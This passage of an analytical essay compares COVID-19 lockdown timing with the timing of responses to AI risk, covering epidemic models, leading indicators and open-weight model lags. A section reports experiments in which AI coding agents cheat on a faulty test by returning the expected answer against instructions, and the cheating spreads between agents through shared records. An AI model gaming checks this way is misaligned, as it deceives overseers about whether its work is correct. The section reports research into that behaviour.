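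Care homes account for some of the remaining difference. They had about 28% of England's deaths by August 2020, and infections among residents kept rising after the lockdown began, so an earlier lockdown would probably have protected residents less than other people. Arnold and colleagues calculate deaths by applying a fixed fatality ratio to cases, so their estimate of 34,000 fewer deaths assumes that care homes would have benefited as much as the general population. They say their figures for deaths are less certain than those for cases.

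The two results are for different scenarios. Making Boris Johnson's lockdown broadcast a week sooner, with nothing else changed, would have cut first-wave deaths by about half. The reduction could have been closer to three-quarters if the public and the government had both begun to respond a week sooner.

### Estimates for other countries

*Cross-Country Comparisons of Covid-19* (Balmford, Annan and colleagues, 2020) fits the same model to several countries and moves each lockdown by three days. The table gives the average estimates for deaths up to 24 June 2020.

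| Country | Deaths avoided, three days earlier | Deaths added, three days later |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 51,100 | 90,000 |
| United Kingdom | 20,000 | 32,000 |
| Italy | 18,100 | 29,100 |
| Germany | 4,000 | 7,900 |
| Denmark | 300 | 500 |
| South Korea | 105 | 182 |

The same three-day delay matters hundreds of times more in the United States than in South Korea, and population explains only a small part of the difference. South Korea acted when few people were infected, so there were fewer infections to multiply during the delay. Hesitating for a day or two does less harm when a government has kept its outbreak small.

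The British estimate is surprisingly high, since Balmford and colleagues attribute nearly as many lives to three days as Knock and colleagues attribute to a week in England. Balmford and colleagues use one rate of transmission before lockdown and a lower one during it, so they count everything people did to protect themselves in the days before 23 March as part of the lockdown. When they move the lockdown date, the effect of those precautions moves too. The 95% interval is also wide, from 8,800 to 38,000.

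Other models of early, fast-growing epidemics give similar proportions. Steinegger and colleagues found that starting Spain's whole response two and a half days earlier would have halved infections, while starting it two and a half days later would have doubled them. *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) compared strict distancing in Germany from 16 March with the same measures five days earlier or later. According to the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, the five-day shift changed the total by a factor of at least three. The review also describes a model of China's epidemic that gave about 41,000 cases by the end of April if controls had begun five days earlier and 352,000 if they had begun five days later.

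Pei, Kandula and Shaman modelled the spread of COVID-19 between US counties using reported cases and data on people's movements. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), a summary of the first version, reports that acting one to two weeks earlier would have averted 62% of recorded infections and 55% of deaths. Arnold and colleagues cite slightly different figures from the same work: 57% of infections and 54% of deaths averted by 3 May if action had come one week earlier, and 89% of both if it had come two weeks earlier. A Johns Hopkins appraisal of the same title notes that the model lumps all control measures together and applies mainly to densely populated cities. The model therefore gives little guidance on which measures needed to come sooner, or on whether a rural county should have acted at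 the same time as New York.

These estimates agree partly because they share a method. Each takes the growth rate before the restriction, extends or shortens the period of growth, and assumes that people would have behaved the same way on the new dates. The method cannot test that assumption. Far fewer people had died by early March, so some of the public might have ignored an order then that they obeyed a week or two later.

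The Irish study includes a case where growth was slower. Kamiya and colleagues used hospital admissions to estimate how much people mixed each week in the Republic of Ireland and in Northern Ireland, then moved the pattern of contact around each of three lockdowns 7 or 14 days earlier. In most cases, hospital admissions over the next 50 days would have fallen substantially. For the second lockdown, in autumn 2020, a shift of seven days gave an inconclusive result in both places. Contact had already dropped to about 60% of normal during October, and it rose again during the lockdown. An earlier start therefore had little fast growth to prevent, and it also meant that people started to mix again sooner.

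### Places that locked down at different stages

Comparisons between real places avoid some of these assumptions, though they introduce others. *Mitigation Policies and COVID-19–Associated Mortality* (Fuller, Hakim and colleagues, 2021), a CDC study, compared 37 European countries at the same stage of their epidemics. It recorded each country's stringency index on the first day that daily deaths averaged 0.02 per 100,000 people, about 13 deaths a day in Britain, and then counted deaths up to 30 June 2020.

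Britain reached this point on 16 March with a score of 16.7, the lowest of the 37 countries, while Serbia reached it on 27 March with a score of 100. After adjusting for the date, hospital beds, age, population density and national income, each extra point on the index was associated with 0.55 fewer deaths per 100,000 by the end of June (95% interval 0.27 to 0.82). Fuller and colleagues estimate that if the 26 countries that scored below 80 had scored 80, about 74,000 fewer people would have died, including 22,776 in the United Kingdom, 13,365 in France and 9,346 in Spain.

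A score of 80 on 16 March would have meant roughly a British lockdown a week earlier, so the estimate of about 23,000 lives is close to what Knock and colleagues found for England by a completely different method. The match is partly luck, because the European comparison is uncertain enough to allow any figure from about 11,000 to 34,000.

Countries with low scores may also have differed in ways the adjustments miss. They were mostly in western Europe, including Belgium, Switzerland, Sweden, France and Spain, while the highest scores were mostly in the Balkans and eastern Europe. Differences in travel links or in how deaths were recorded could explain some of the gap. The speed of the epidemic could too, because a country with a faster epidemic has less time to act before reaching the threshold and will have more deaths afterwards, even if its policy is just as good. The index also gives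 a good deal of credit to local rules, so Italy already scored 69.9 on 2 March, a week before its national lockdown.

*Timing matters* (Huber and Langen, 2020) compares regions of Germany and Switzerland that were under nearly the same rules. Both countries closed shops, schools and restaurants nationwide within a few days in mid-March, when the virus had spread much further in some regions than in others. The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had reached one confirmed infection per 10,000 residents on 5 March, but St. Gallen reached that level only on 16 March, the day of the closures. The lockdown therefore came eleven days later in Basel-Stadt's epidemic than in St. Gallen's, although neither canton had chosen the date.

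The study compares regions on the same day of their own epidemics and adjusts for features such as population density, age and income. After four weeks, German counties where the closures came late had about 0.6 more deaths per 10,000 people than counties where the closures came early. With a more flexible statistical method, the difference was about 1. Each day of delay added 0.04 to 0.05 deaths per 10,000. Earlier closures in the late counties alone might have prevented between 1,300 and 2,100 deaths. In Switzerland, the late regions had one to two more deaths and almost four more hospital admissions per 10,000 after six weeks, but these figures are imprecise because there were only 27 regions (including Liechtenstein).

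In both countries the difference in deaths took two and a half to three weeks to appear. That is about the usual time from infection to death, which makes it more likely that the closures caused the difference. Huber and Langen cannot rule out other causes, since the late German counties were three times as densely populated as the early ones. Residents of places the virus reached later also had more time to hear about outbreaks elsewhere and take precautions. The comparison is still better evidence than one between countries, because it largely removes the differences between governments that act early and those that act late.

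### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Heather Hallett, judged that the response of the country's four governments was often "too little, too late". According to its *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), ministers should have imposed the lockdown a week earlier, on or immediately after 16 March 2020, which would have led to approximately 23,000 fewer deaths in England up to 1 July.

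The announcement attributes this figure to modelling but does not name the model. The figure matches the result from Knock and colleagues in size, area and end date, so it is probably the same estimate. People who cite the Inquiry and the 2021 paper as separate confirmation are most likely counting one model twice.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also concluded that if the advisory restrictions of 16 March, such as self-isolation and social distancing, had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary. The evidence for a shorter lockdown is fairly good. Arnold and colleagues estimated that acting a week earlier would have brought daily cases down to their 1 June level after 35 days of lockdown instead of 69. Balmford and colleagues observed that countries that locked down earlier tended to have shorter lockdowns.

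It is harder to show that Britain could have avoided a lockdown altogether. Under the advice alone, cases were still growing by 6% a day, doubling every twelve days. Knock and colleagues found that only the national lockdowns, not the limits on gatherings or the local restrictions of autumn 2020, consistently brought the reproduction number below 1. Earlier advice would have gained time, since the doubling time before it was under four days. These models do not address whether Britain could have used that time to build enough testing and contact tracing to stop the epidemic without a lockdown.

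The Inquiry rejected the opposite criticism, that the governments were wrong to lock down on 23 March. It found that they had received clear advice to lock down and that the growth in infections would otherwise have led to an unacceptable loss of life. It also found that their earlier failure to act had put them in that position.

### When people act before the government

Many people stayed at home before anyone ordered them to. In Spain, movement began to fall around 10 March, five days before the national lockdown and at about the time Madrid and part of the Basque Country closed their schools. In Ireland, contact between people had already fallen to about 60% of normal when the first lockdown began on 28 March. Reviews such as the one by Herby and colleagues conclude that lockdowns had only small effects on deaths. If they are right, changing the date of an order might achieve little.

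This objection is a strong one against models that attribute the whole fall in transmission to the lockdown. Balmford and colleagues warn against reading too much into their estimate that lockdowns saved more than 14 million lives, because people would have kept their distance anyway. There is also some evidence that the strictest measures added little. Huber and Langen found that German states with curfews had no fewer deaths than those that only banned groups of more than two.

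In *Mobility restrictions were associated with reductions in COVID-19 incidence* (2021), Oh, Lee and colleagues studied phone data from 36 countries and found a similar limit. Early in the pandemic, cutting travel to workplaces, shops and stations by up to 40% generally went with fewer new cases, but larger cuts went with little further reduction. The association was clear in 19 countries in the early phase and in only 11 later. The study cannot separate the effect of reduced movement from the effects of masks, testing or other changes that came at the same time.

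The objection is weaker against the claim that delay is harmful. Steinegger and colleagues estimated that if neither the public nor the regional authorities in Spain had responded before the national lockdown, deaths would have risen from the 27,800 reported to about 45,400 (95% interval 37,400 to 58,000). Voluntary action saved lives because it came early, while infections were still doubling every two or three days. Whoever deserves the credit for slowing the virus, the growth in infections during the delay was just as harmful.

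People also tend to act on visible harm. Before the Spanish lockdown, movement fell most in the provinces with the most recorded cases (correlation −0.74, excluding the two largest outbreaks). Those cases reflected infections from about two weeks earlier, so the public was also following a reactive trigger. A government with better information could improve on this by warning people sooner, even without issuing an order.

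Local caution may also explain why London's death rate in the first wave was only 11% above England's average. London's epidemic began about two weeks before most of the country's, and two weeks of growth at 21% a day would multiply infections fourteenfold. Its residents are younger, and an infection there was about two-thirds as likely to be fatal as in England overall, but adjusting for this still implies less than twice the national rate of infection. Londoners may have changed their behaviour sooner than others, or the virus may have spread at different speeds in different regions. In either case, the simple formula can greatly exaggerate the effect of a head start when conditions change.

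### Later waves and lockdowns that come too early

An early lockdown leaves more people susceptible, and some of them may catch the virus later. Knock and colleagues acknowledge that locking down England a week earlier could have led to a larger second wave, unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions. They estimate that the effective reproduction number was 0.88 during the second lockdown, in November 2020. Without the immunity people had gained in the first wave, it would have been about 1.05 at the same level of contact, and infections would probably have kept growing. The estimate of 23,000 lives saved therefore covers only the first wave, and the net number saved over the whole year could be smaller.

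Even so, a postponed infection was usually less dangerous. The share of infected people in England who died fell from about 1.0% at the start of the first wave to 0.8% by its end, as doctors gained experience and pressure on hospitals eased. Regulators authorised the first vaccines in December 2020. Someone who avoided the virus in March had a better chance of surviving it in October, and might be vaccinated before catching it. The benefit depended on governments using the time, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that none of the four UK governments had given enough attention to a possible second wave.

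A restriction can come too early if the government can neither extend nor repeat it, as in the model by Di Lauro and colleagues. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2020) calculated the best timing for reducing the peak, the largest share of people infected at once. They then examined what happens if a government misses that timing.

With an R0 of 3 and a 28-day restriction, perfect timing cuts peak infections from about 30% of the population to under 15%. The best plan lets some immunity build up through infection before the restriction starts, and it produces two equal peaks, one during the restriction and one after it. Morris and colleagues conclude that if no second peak follows a temporary restriction, the government probably acted too late.

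The ideal starting date falls while infections are growing almost exponentially, so small timing errors have large effects. If the restriction starts a week late, the peak is barely lower than with no restriction. If it starts a week early, a large second peak follows, but it is lower and later than the peak after a late start. Starting early also leaves time to correct the error, because the worst peak comes after the restriction ends. After a late start, the peak has already happened by the time anyone can measure it.

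In the model, which is deliberately simple, everyone mixes evenly, and the government knows exactly how many people are infected and can stop transmission completely for a time. The result about starting too early applies only to restrictions that cannot be extended or repeated, but most governments in 2020 extended and repeated theirs. Morris and colleagues recommend against aiming for the perfect date, and suggest combining a strong temporary restriction with a weaker one that stays in place throughout, such as measures that reduce R0 by a quarter. The weaker measures add little if the timing is perfect, but they make a late start much less harmful because they slow the growth of infections.

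## What grows in AI, and how it differs from an epidemic

Delay did so much harm in March 2020 because infections cause more infections, and the number kept doubling until something interrupted the spread. Applying that lesson to AI requires a quantity that grows in a similar way. The candidates are what models can do, how many people use them, how many copies are available and how much harm people record. These grow at different speeds and for different reasons, and growth in one does not always cause further growth.

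### Capability

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues reported in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) that the best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The top score had doubled about four times, or once every three months. That pace cannot last, because the score would pass 100% in about four more months. The pace also depends heavily on one model, since Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

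Task length is a better basis for a doubling time because it has no ceiling. METR, which evaluates AI models, pays skilled professionals to attempt its test tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most real work.

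In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At the fastest of these rates, GPT-5's horizon would grow to 16 hours in about eight months. In May 2026, nine months after GPT-5's release, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because few of its tasks were still hard enough. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were improving rapidly and that the improvement was becoming harder to measure.

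A quantity can double regularly without any process like contagion. AI capability has grown largely because developers have spent more on computing power and found better training methods, and it could double regularly as long as they keep doing so. But AI now does some of the research that improves AI, so past growth may also cause further growth.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 examining the acceleration of AI R&D. As Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks,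 and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into stages. Better models add to the research workforce, the larger workforce adds to total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he previously believed. The second is less certain, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, and a shortage of it could still slow them later.

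The loop has a threshold, much as an epidemic does at a reproduction number of 1. With computing power held fixed, AI research accelerates only if each improvement shortens the wait for the next one of the same size. If the wait gets longer, progress continues but slows. Above the threshold, AI could grow more dangerously than a virus, because its doubling time would keep shrinking. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. A doubled pace is evidence that the loop exists, but one doubling cannot establish that the acceleration will compound.

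### Users and copies

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. They report that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer, though very unevenly. In some countries over half the population uses it, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

AI use spreads partly by imitation, as when someone shows a colleague a tool that saves an hour, and in this respect it spreads more like an infection than AI capability does. Use also brings in revenue that pays for better models. But 700 million users can double fewer than four times before they exceed the world's population. Growth in use can also slow itself, because each new user takes up computing capacity that a company has to build, whereas a virus can spread without anyone building anything. In July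 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3. Demand had overwhelmed the company's computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026) in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

Moonshot also planned to release Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone with the weights of such an open-weight model and enough hardware can run, modify and share it. The number of available copies has no useful doubling time, because release makes weights that only the company held available to anyone almost at once. Each copy can be the source of another, as with an infection, but the number of copies is a poor measure of danger, because a single copy may be enough for a skilled criminal while thousands of others sit unused. The volume of text that hosting companies process is a better guide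 to the scale of use. SemiAnalysis reports that one host, Fireworks, handles over 40 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day.

### Recorded harm

A comparison with the pandemic needs figures for harm most of all, but these are the weakest. Bengio and colleagues find many well-documented cases of people using AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images. Systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited. Much of the evidence on AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses.

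Incident databases do not fill this gap, because they rely heavily on news reports. The number of recorded incidents depends on the share that people notice and report. If press coverage doubles in a year while the true number of incidents stays the same, recorded incidents will appear to have a doubling time of twelve months. Case counts had the same weakness in 2020 as testing expanded, but researchers could compare them with hospital admissions and deaths.

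AI has few such checks. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never learn that AI produced it, and a company whose system fails has reasons not to report it. Dramatic cases also attract more coverage than a steady run of small ones. So a rising count is a reason to investigate, but it cannot provide the doubling time that the delay formula requires.

Some harms lead to more of the same, since a fraud that works attracts imitators. Others prompt defences, as when a bank stops accepting voice recognition after a theft. Whether past harm causes further harm probably depends on the kind of harm, so a single growth rate for "AI harm" would mean little even with perfect records.

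### Doublings during a slow response

The delay formula, 2^(L/D), can still show what an assumed doubling time would imply. The table compares a 12-month response lag in AI with the 17-day lag worked out earlier for the pandemic.

| What grows | Doubling time | Response lag | Doublings during the lag | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections in early 2020 | 3 days | 17 days | 5.7 | 51-fold |
| AI harm, slower assumption | 6 months | 12 months | 2 | 4-fold |
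| AI harm, faster assumption | 3 months | 12 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| Task length since 2023 (METR) | 131 days | 12 months | 2.8 | 7-fold |
| Task length since 2024 (METR) | 89 days | 12 months | 4.1 | 17-fold |

Even if harm from AI doubles every three months, a year's delay allows fewer doublings than 17 days did in the spring of 2020, when infections doubled every three days. The delay would have to reach 17 months to allow as many, or 34 months if harm doubles every six months. Under the formula's assumptions, restricting AI one month earlier avoids 21% of the harm at the faster rate and 11% at the slower one, whereas acting one week earlier in the pandemic would have avoided 80% of infections.

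If a government could restrict AI within 17 days, this kind of growth would pose little danger, since a harm that doubles every three months grows by only 14% in that time. The danger of acting late comes mainly from slow detection and slow institutions. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model, which is quick compared with passing a law. If a law takes three years, a harm that doubles every six months could grow 64-fold before it passes, and one that doubles every three months could grow about 4,000-fold, though most harms would reach some other limit first.

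The two rows on task length describe capability. They would apply to harm only if harm grew in proportion to capability, and there is no good evidence that it does.

### Where the formula fails

The formula multiplies a harm that already exists. If the harm is one large event, such as the release of an engineered pathogen, the total is zero until the day it happens, and doubling zero gives zero. Delay then matters because the event might happen during the lag. If the chance is h in each month, the probability over L months is

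1 − (1 − h)^L.

If the event a restriction is meant to prevent has a 1% chance of happening each month, a 12-month lag carries a risk of about 11%. If the monthly chance starts at 1% and doubles every six months as models improve, the risk is about 23%. These figures are only illustrative, but in both cases waiting is dangerous and there are no rising case numbers to react to, so a reactive trigger would fire only after the event had happened.

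Capability can also rise a long way without visible harm, because harm requires someone who has access to the model, wants to misuse it and can get past the safeguards. Anthropic offers the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. Releasing the two without conditions would probably cause different amounts of harm, even though their capability is the same.

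Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the models may have been less useful than people feared, or nobody may have tried. As with lockdowns, the thermostat problem makes it hard to tell which explanation is right, because a successful restriction removes the evidence that it was needed.

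Epidemics eventually slow down without any restriction. With an R0 of 2.5, for example, infections start to decline once 60% of the population is immune. Nothing comparable guarantees a peak in AI harm. People learn from minor harms to recognise scams, and companies patch their software, but a more capable model may get around those defences. Di Lauro and colleagues' argument for delaying a single short restriction depends on immunity building up first, so it does not apply to AI.

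AI has no equivalent of recovery either. Infected people soon stop being infectious, so infections fall once people reduce their contacts. A restriction on deployment does not make existing models less capable, and it cannot recall copies already downloaded. It may therefore stop harm from growing without reducing it. In that case the formula understates the damage from acting late, because a 16-fold increase during the lag would persist after the restriction.

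### Cheating that spreads between agents

The closest thing to literal contagion in AI occurs among agents that can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Some agents cheated by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

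In the largest of 17 experiments, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, doubling about every two rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

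Copying the planted agent cannot explain all of this. At most six of the 191 other agents in a network (about 3%) could have seen its code by the first of those rounds, so most of the initial 11% must have had another source. A further experiment suggests that one source was seeing honest teammates fail. In that experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record of teammates' work was empty.

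Experiments in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw give stronger evidence of copying. When the shared record contained one cheat labelled as accepted, cheating rose from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% in another. Rejecting cheats only partly prevented copying. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that later saw them also cheated.

When an honest agent warned the others about the faulty test before the system had accepted a cheat, 20% of them cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after acceptance. In the large networks, warnings kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% where the honest agents stayed silent. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes a similar pattern for ideas and goals that agents pass on in ordinary messages and save in files. These did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about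 self-propagating ideas.

Vaid's experiments are direct evidence that early action can work better than late action against one kind of AI misbehaviour, but they do not show that such behaviour spreads through the world like a virus. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

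In the experiments, the cheating spread through a shared record while the models' weights stayed the same. Whoever runs the system can edit or delete that record, but no health authority has that kind of control over a virus. Models also differed greatly in how readily they copied the cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. These results don't give a growth rate for cheating among agents in commercial use, let alone for AI harm in general.

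### Open-weight models and imported infections

A developer that withholds a model controls only its own copies, and another developer may soon publish the weights of a similarly capable model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched each major open-weight model's score on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, when the gap had grown to 93 days. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

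Other estimates of the lag are longer. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public data and eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers may have trained some open models on the public questions, which would make them look closer to the leaders than they are. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models. None of these general scores measures a particular danger, and a model three months behind overall could be much further behind in biology.

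Still, the lag limits what one firm's restriction can achieve. If a firm withholds a model and nobody else does, the restriction may delay wide access to a similar capability by two to ten months. The delay only postpones the danger unless people use it to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the model can find.

Countries that restricted travel in 2020 faced a similar limit. If a border closure stops 90% of infected arrivals but the virus spreads freely inside the country, the outbreak starts with a tenth as many cases and then follows the same curve, delayed by the time it takes to grow tenfold. That delay is log₂(10), or about 3.3, doubling times, which is about ten days if infections double every three days. Stopping 99% adds only another ten days.

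An imported infection starts as one case, and Australia's contact tracers could isolate a small cluster before it grew. An open-weight model, by contrast, has its full capability as soon as the first person downloads and runs it, so there is no early stage in which the authorities can contain it. But serving a large model to many people takes a lot of hardware, as Moonshot's trouble with Kimi K3 illustrates. A government can restrict the companies that host open-weight models on its territory, which would limit large-scale use but might not stop a small group that needs only a few answers and has its own machines.

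A country could also forbid its developers to publish weights, but the effect would depend on the country. On Raschka's figures, the most capable open-weight model is Chinese, so an American ban would have left it available. A Chinese ban would have left Amazon Ergo, which is about three months further behind, as the most capable open-weight model.

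## Leading indicators and how reliably they lead

Preventive triggers depend on leading indicators. Health authorities had several to choose from in 2020, and those that gave the earliest warning were usually the least reliable predictors of how many people would fall ill. AI developers and regulators face a similar trade-off, and they have no record of past catastrophes to check their indicators against.

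### Four epidemic indicators

| Indicator | When it changes | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility data | Before infections change | The link between movement and infection is loose and varies over time |
| Virus in wastewater | Around the time people first feel ill | Rain dilutes the sample, and infected people shed very different amounts |
| Reported cases | 12 to 16 days after infection in Spain's first wave | The count depends on how many people get tested |
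| Hospital admissions | About 11 days after infection | The share of infections that need hospital care varies with age and immunity |

Mobility changes first because people have to meet before they can infect one another. Phone data can help forecast how a new rule or a public holiday will affect an epidemic already under way. They don't help detect a new one, because people move around as usual while a virus spreads unnoticed. Even during the pandemic, the link between mobility and infections was loose, and Oh and colleagues found that it held in fewer countries as time went on.

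Wastewater seemed to offer early warning without anyone having to get tested. Peccia, Zulli and colleagues (2020) measured the virus's genetic material in sewage sludge from New Haven, Connecticut, for more than ten weeks in spring 2020, in *Measurement of SARS-CoV-2 RNA in wastewater tracks community infection dynamics*. The concentration rose and fell with the local epidemic, but how far it led depended on which measure of the epidemic it was compared with.

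| Compared with | Lead of the sewage signal |
|---|---|
| Positive tests, by the day of the swab | 0 to 2 days |
| Hospital admissions | 1 to 4 days |
| Positive tests, by the day of the report | 6 to 8 days |

New Haven's sewage signal led reported cases by a week, nearly all of it because laboratories took time to return results. If the city had reported its tests on the day of the swab, the sewage would have given two days' notice at most. When infections double every three days, an outbreak grows about fivefold in a week and about 26% in a day. Wastewater monitoring therefore helped a city a great deal only if its test results were slow and it analysed the sludge at once.

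The figures also imply that reported cases in New Haven trailed hospital admissions by two to seven days, although people normally fall ill and get tested before they need a hospital. Slow reporting can turn a leading indicator into a lagging one, which is a good reason to measure an indicator's lead from the day an official sees the number.

Hospital admissions rise later than infections, but they are a reliable indicator. Hospitals count their patients even when tests are scarce, and the share of infected people who need hospital care changes slowly enough that a rise in admissions over two weeks almost certainly reflects a rise in infections. The two best-known trigger rules of 2020 both used hospital data.

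### Two preset rules

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually known as Report 9. They projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if nobody did anything, then simulated a rule that would switch restrictions on and off until a vaccine arrived.

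Officials would count the new COVID-19 patients diagnosed in intensive care each week. In the report's main illustration, they would close schools and universities and impose social distancing on the whole population once the count passed 100. They would lift both measures when it fell below 50 and reimpose them if it passed 100 again. People with symptoms would isolate throughout, and their households would quarantine. The gap between the two thresholds keeps the restrictions from switching on and off repeatedly when the count hovers around a single number. With an R0 of 2.2, the closures would be in force about two-thirds of the time.

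Ferguson and colleagues simulated switching on restrictions at thresholds from 60 to 400 intensive-care admissions a week, and lower thresholds led to fewer deaths. They advised acting before admissions exceeded 200 a week, because intensive-care figures reflect infections from two to three weeks earlier. How cautious that threshold is depends on how fast infections double. Infections in their simulation initially doubled every five days, a rate at which 200 weekly admissions would grow to about 2,100 over a 17-day lag. At Europe's three-day doubling time, they would grow to about 10,000.

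The general rule follows from the delay formula. If hospitals can take K new patients a week, restrictions take L days to affect admissions, and infections double every D days, the highest safe threshold is about

K / 2^(L/D).

An earlier indicator shortens L, so the threshold can be higher. A late indicator requires a low threshold, and low counts are noisy. A weekly count that averages 100 will vary by about 10 from chance alone, but one that averages 4 will vary by about 2, which is half its value. An authority that compensates for a slow signal with a very low threshold will therefore have more false alarms.

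Duque, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, worked out when Austin, Texas, should impose a stay-at-home order. Their rule imposes one when daily COVID-19 hospital admissions pass a threshold and relaxes it after the surge subsides. To set the threshold, they simulated many possible epidemics and searched for the levels that would keep patients within local hospital capacity with the fewest days of lockdown. When they assumed that relaxing social distancing raises the risk of infection sixfold, the best rule led to 135 days of lockdown by September 2021 (90% interval 126 to 141) and 2,929 deaths (2,837 to 3,026). These intervals are narrow because they leave out the largest uncertainty, whether people would behave as the model assumed.

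Austin adopted a strategy based on this method. By the winter of 2020, the threshold for the city's highest alert stage was a seven-day average of more than 50 new hospital admissions a day, in an area of a little over two million people. If 30% of hospital patients need intensive care, as Ferguson and colleagues assumed, that threshold is roughly fifteen times as high, relative to population, as Report 9's limit of 200 intensive-care patients a week. Report 9's rule was meant to keep infections low, while Austin's was meant to keep hospitals from overflowing and cause as little disruption as possible.

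Both teams could work backwards from the hospital capacity they wanted to protect, because they knew roughly how many beds there were and how many infections would fill them. There is no equivalent capacity figure for an AI model that might help someone build a weapon, and nobody knows how many victims a given test score implies.

### From training compute to near misses

AI indicators also appear in a rough order, which follows the life of a model.

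| Indicator | When it is available | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training starts | The planned amount of calculation | How efficiently the developer uses it |
| Pretraining loss | During the first stage of training | How well the raw model predicts text | Everything the model learns later |
| Benchmarks | Soon after training | Success on a fixed set of tasks | The disorder of real work |
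| Dangerous-capability tests | Usually before release | Skills relevant to a particular harm | Whether a person could put them to use |
| Trials with human users | Months after a model exists | What people achieve with its help | Whether anyone wants to do harm |
| Near misses | Once the model is in use | A route to harm that nearly worked | Events that nobody notices or reports |

Each indicator further down the table leaves less time to act but requires less guesswork. Someone who knows only how much compute a developer plans to use has to guess how capable the model will be, what it will be good at, who will get access to it and what they will try to do. After a near miss, an investigator knows that a system came close to causing harm in actual use, but by then the model may have millions of users.

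The trade-off can be put in numbers. P is again the probability that serious harm is coming, and F the probability that the signal fires when it is not. Let H be the probability that the signal fires when the harm is coming. Once the signal has fired, the probability of serious harm is

P × H / (P × H + (1 − P) × F).

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one model in twenty would cause serious harm without a restriction, and that an early signal fires for 95% of those models and for half of the harmless ones. A model that sets off the signal has a 9% chance of being dangerous. If a later signal catches the same share of dangerous models but fires for just 5% of the harmless ones, the chance is 50%. For influenza or COVID-19, researchers can estimate a signal's hit rate and false-alarm rate from past waves. No one can do that for a catastrophe that has never happened, so any claim that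 an AI indicator reliably precedes disaster has to rest on argument rather than on past cases.

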